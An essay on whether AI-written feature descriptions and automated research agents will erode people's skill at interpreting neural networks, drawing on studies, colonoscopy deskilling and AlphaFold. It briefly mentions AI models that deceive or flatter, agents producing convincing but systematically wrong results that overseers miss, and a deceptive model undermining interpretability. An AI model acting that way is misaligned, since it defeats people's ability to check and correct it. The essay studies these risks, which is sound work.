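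In 2023, Bills and colleagues found that human contractors' descriptions of neurons scored higher than GPT-4's, though both did badly in absolute terms. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the model they studied had a description that scored 0.8 or more. In 2024, the research group Transluce reported in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that a small model trained for the job could match a human expert on automatic measures. When Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits in 2025, they still generally trusted their own labels more than automatic ones. These findings are compatible because on automatic measures, descriptions are scored by how well they help predict activations, while someone tracing a circuit needs to know what a feature contributes to one particular output.

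### Good scores for bad descriptions

If AI models both write and grade the descriptions, people may never learn of mistakes the models share. Kim and colleagues built a tool for checking such descriptions and gave it to three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience. Each researcher sorted the 16,384 features of one SAE into five categories with the help of descriptions from three AI models.

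Some of the faults came from the explainers, whose descriptions could capture a shared topic but miss a shared spelling, or the reverse. Others came from the SAE. Some features fired on snippets with nothing in common, so no description could have been right. In other cases, two features split a single pattern arbitrarily. One expert found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each description was accurate on its own, and the expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two features.

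Kim and colleagues compared the experts with a simple rule based on the automatic scores. The rule identified only 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern and classed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts identified between 67% and 87%. But the experts were too strict with well-explained features, identifying 55% to 75% of them, compared with 84% for the rule. On an overall measure from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight, the rule scored 0.36 and the experts between 0.37 and 0.41.

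That overall result understates how well the experts did. Each gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a simple classifier extended those decisions to the rest. The experts' own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29. Combining the three experts' work raised the overall score to 0.62, mainly because it replaced many of the classifier's labels with human ones.

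So researchers can't rely on automatic scores alone, but the checking may not need to be done by a person. Kim and colleagues did not test a strong AI model as a checker with the same displays, and the models that wrote the descriptions were far behind the best available in late 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 also helped set the reference answers. The model and one of the researchers labelled the test features separately, and the researcher then read the model's reasons before choosing each final label.

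Reading a description first may also impair a person's judgement. One expert usually looked at a summary of the AI descriptions before the snippets. For one feature, the summary was "missing". The expert found few snippets that fitted and marked the description as inadequate, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. Kim and colleagues count this as anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer you see. The other two experts, who looked at the snippets first, showed no such effect. The first expert could equally have been right to reconsider. Either way, someone who starts with the answer gets less practice at finding the pattern.

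### AI agents that do research

Labelling features is only a small part of research, and AI agents can now do much more. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that would remove ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, from small open models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind in parallel. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could see each other's results.

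For comparison, 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look somewhat better than it was.

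Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. This result is more worrying for anyone who hopes that experienced researchers will always have something to add, though all the agents had first read the same survey of published human work.

The agents were not reading networks, and they had benchmarks that showed whether each attempt worked. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

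People may not keep the job of designing experiments for long either. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had a separate agent write the code, so that only the choice of experiments and the conclusions differed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt. The margin of error ran from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

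Deciding which research is worth doing seems harder for models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team used these scores to build a test of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher had confidently rated one proposal much higher than the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

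Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test used so few pairs that each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it can't show which model judges best. But the results give little evidence that this kind of judgement improves along with other abilities.

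The 77% also makes human judgement look more reliable than it usually is, because the test includes only clear cases. Before the discussions and any filtering for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. When the team posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. The models may also have misunderstood the task. Each proposal answered a question, and both the researchers and the models were told not to focus on how well it did so, but the models often did anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared one, though there were only 18 such pairs.

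### Colonoscopists after three months with AI

None of these experiments measures how working with AI affects people's own skill. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI assistance in late 2021. After the introduction, doctors used AI for some patients and not for others. Among patients examined without it, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points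 (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, though a drop that large in three months would be alarming if it had. There was no comparison group of doctors who never used the system. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and the number of colonoscopies rose by almost three-quarters, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. When doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, which also suggests causes other than lost skill. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the system couldn't make up for it, or something else had reduced the detection rate for all patients.

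If the doctors did get worse, they may have got used to waiting for the box and started searching less actively, though they probably still knew what an adenoma looks like. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but the researchers did not follow the doctors long enough to see whether they recovered. A newcomer to interpretability who has relied on AI descriptions from the first day may be worse off because they have no earlier skill to recover, but the study included no comparable beginners.

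### What crystallographers expected after AlphaFold

Crystallographers faced the same question when AlphaFold began to predict protein structures accurately. A prediction gives them a good provisional model of almost any protein, so they can usually skip the extra experiments they once needed to estimate the phases. The team behind CCP4, which has supplied crystallographers with software for more than 40 years, expected about 90% of the package to see little use. They noted that a molecular biologist now needed little prior knowledge to solve a structure. They answered "Probably yes" to the question of whether this would affect expertise in the field. They did not yet know how to change their training courses, since most researchers would use only a small part of what the courses taught.

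Kleywegt and Velankar (2022), in *Whither structural biologists?*, were more optimistic. They had heard that students on a crystallography course began to question their careers when a database of AlphaFold's predictions came out. But they expected a huge need for people who could judge which parts of an experimental or predicted structure were reliable enough to answer a biological question.

Such people had plenty to judge. *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* (Read, Baker and colleagues, 2023) points out that AlphaFold's models were generally less accurate than experimental structures and often had large errors in how a protein's parts were positioned relative to each other. AlphaFold also did not show how a protein changes shape when the acidity changes or another molecule binds to it. Read and colleagues had heard that some reviewers of grants and papers nevertheless believed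 experiments had become redundant.

These forecasts came from people who made their living from structural biology, and none of them measured whether crystallographers' skill had changed. The forecasts from CCP4 and from Kleywegt and Velankar could both be right, since the average user may know less about crystallography while a smaller group becomes more valuable for knowing when to distrust a result.

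Crystallographers had a big advantage because AlphaFold estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, and Read and colleagues report that these estimates match the real accuracy rather well. Researchers know this because they can compare the predictions with experimental structures. The scores for feature descriptions have no comparable track record, and the rule based on them missed most of the incoherent features in the DECODE study. For now, people reading networks need their own judgment more than crystallographers do.

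### Why the skill might fade

The best argument that human skill will fade is that few people will have a reason to practise. A researcher who can get a description of any feature in seconds, and who needs results for a paper, will rarely spend an hour working one out by hand. AI will take over the easy cases first, which are the ones beginners learn from. Since a generation of researchers lasts only a few years, one cohort that never learned to read without AI would leave the next with far fewer people to learn from.

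People have kept practising chess long after programs overtook them, but competition rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, so each player still needs the skill. Interpretability has no such rule, and nobody pays researchers to read a neuron unaided. If models become much better than people at every part of the work, it may even be sensible to let most of the skill fade, as long as people have some other way to check whether the models are right.

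Researchers could probably recover this skill more easily than the skill of designing nuclear weapons, since anyone can still run experiments on a small model. But people would have to notice the loss first, and nobody regularly tests how well researchers read models without AI help.

### Checking answers and choosing questions

A second possibility is that people leave routine reading to AI models and concentrate on checking the results and deciding what to investigate. One argument for this is that people can check a large set of descriptions with little labour. If someone reads a random sample of 200 features and finds that 20% of their descriptions are wrong, the share for the whole SAE is probably within about 5.5 percentage points of that, whether it has 16,384 features or 262,144. At 50 seconds per feature, the check would take less than three hours.

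A sample like this shows how reliable the descriptions are on average, but it is unlikely to catch a few dangerous exceptions. If ten features out of 262,144 have descriptions that hide something important, the chance that a random sample of 200 includes any of them is less than 1%. People would need an AI model to suggest where to look, and would then depend on that model's judgement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues raise the related worry that AI agents, even when they are not trying to sabotage the research, could produce convincing results with systematic errors that both people and other agents miss.

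Checking also takes much of the same skill as reading. The DECODE experts could reject a description because they could look for a pattern themselves. Griffin's student found a program's mistake only after rebuilding that part of the protein by hand. Checkers who start without this kind of practice may mostly learn to approve plausible answers. So this outcome preserves the skill only if somebody pays for training that no longer produces results of its own.

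Choosing research questions may seem a safer role for people, since models score poorly on TASTE. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some support for this. It measures how well models predict the research that a community later publishes, and it also had experts rate proposals without knowing who wrote them. The experts rated the models' proposals that did not resemble later work as less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers the models had failed to predict. This suggests that the models were worse at choosing projects and did not merely have different preferences.

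But the advantage could disappear quickly. On TasteVal, models' efficiency at choosing experiments had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. Nobody has shown that models will improve as quickly at choosing problems, but it would be risky to plan a career on the assumption that they won't. If people choose the questions but no longer look at networks, their choices may also get worse, because Cammarata and others often found new questions by looking closely at neurons that didn't fit.

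### Models as teachers

The most hopeful possibility is that AI models teach people to understand them. In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim and colleagues (2025) propose long conversations in which a model works out what a person already knows and adjusts its explanations accordingly. The model would succeed only if the person came to understand. Researchers could also change something inside the model during the conversation and ask it to help explain the effect. Kim and colleagues hope that people could learn concepts this way that no human has had before, instead of falling further behind as models improve.

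People have already learned from stronger programs. Go professionals improved after 2017, and four chess grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves. But a Go program evaluates moves reliably, while a language model can give a fluent but wrong account of its own workings. Been Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their conversational approach may be poorly suited to high-stakes safety work, because a deceptive model would not cooperate. They also expect the approach to be hard to evaluate, because the person's questions and answers shape each conversation.

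A model could be a useful teacher without anyone having to trust its explanations. It could give learners practice at predicting hidden activations, and it could choose features that each learner finds difficult, much as adaptive modules in medicine choose images. One model could do this for thousands of learners at little cost.

Researchers would have to test people without the AI tutor to find out whether they had become better readers. A trial of practice with feedback could include one group that learns with a tutor and another that uses AI descriptions in ordinary work, and then test everyone alone. If the tutored group did best, and still did best some months later, models would be adding to human skill. If the group did well only with the tutor, its members would have learned to use a good tool but would be no better prepared to notice its mistakes.
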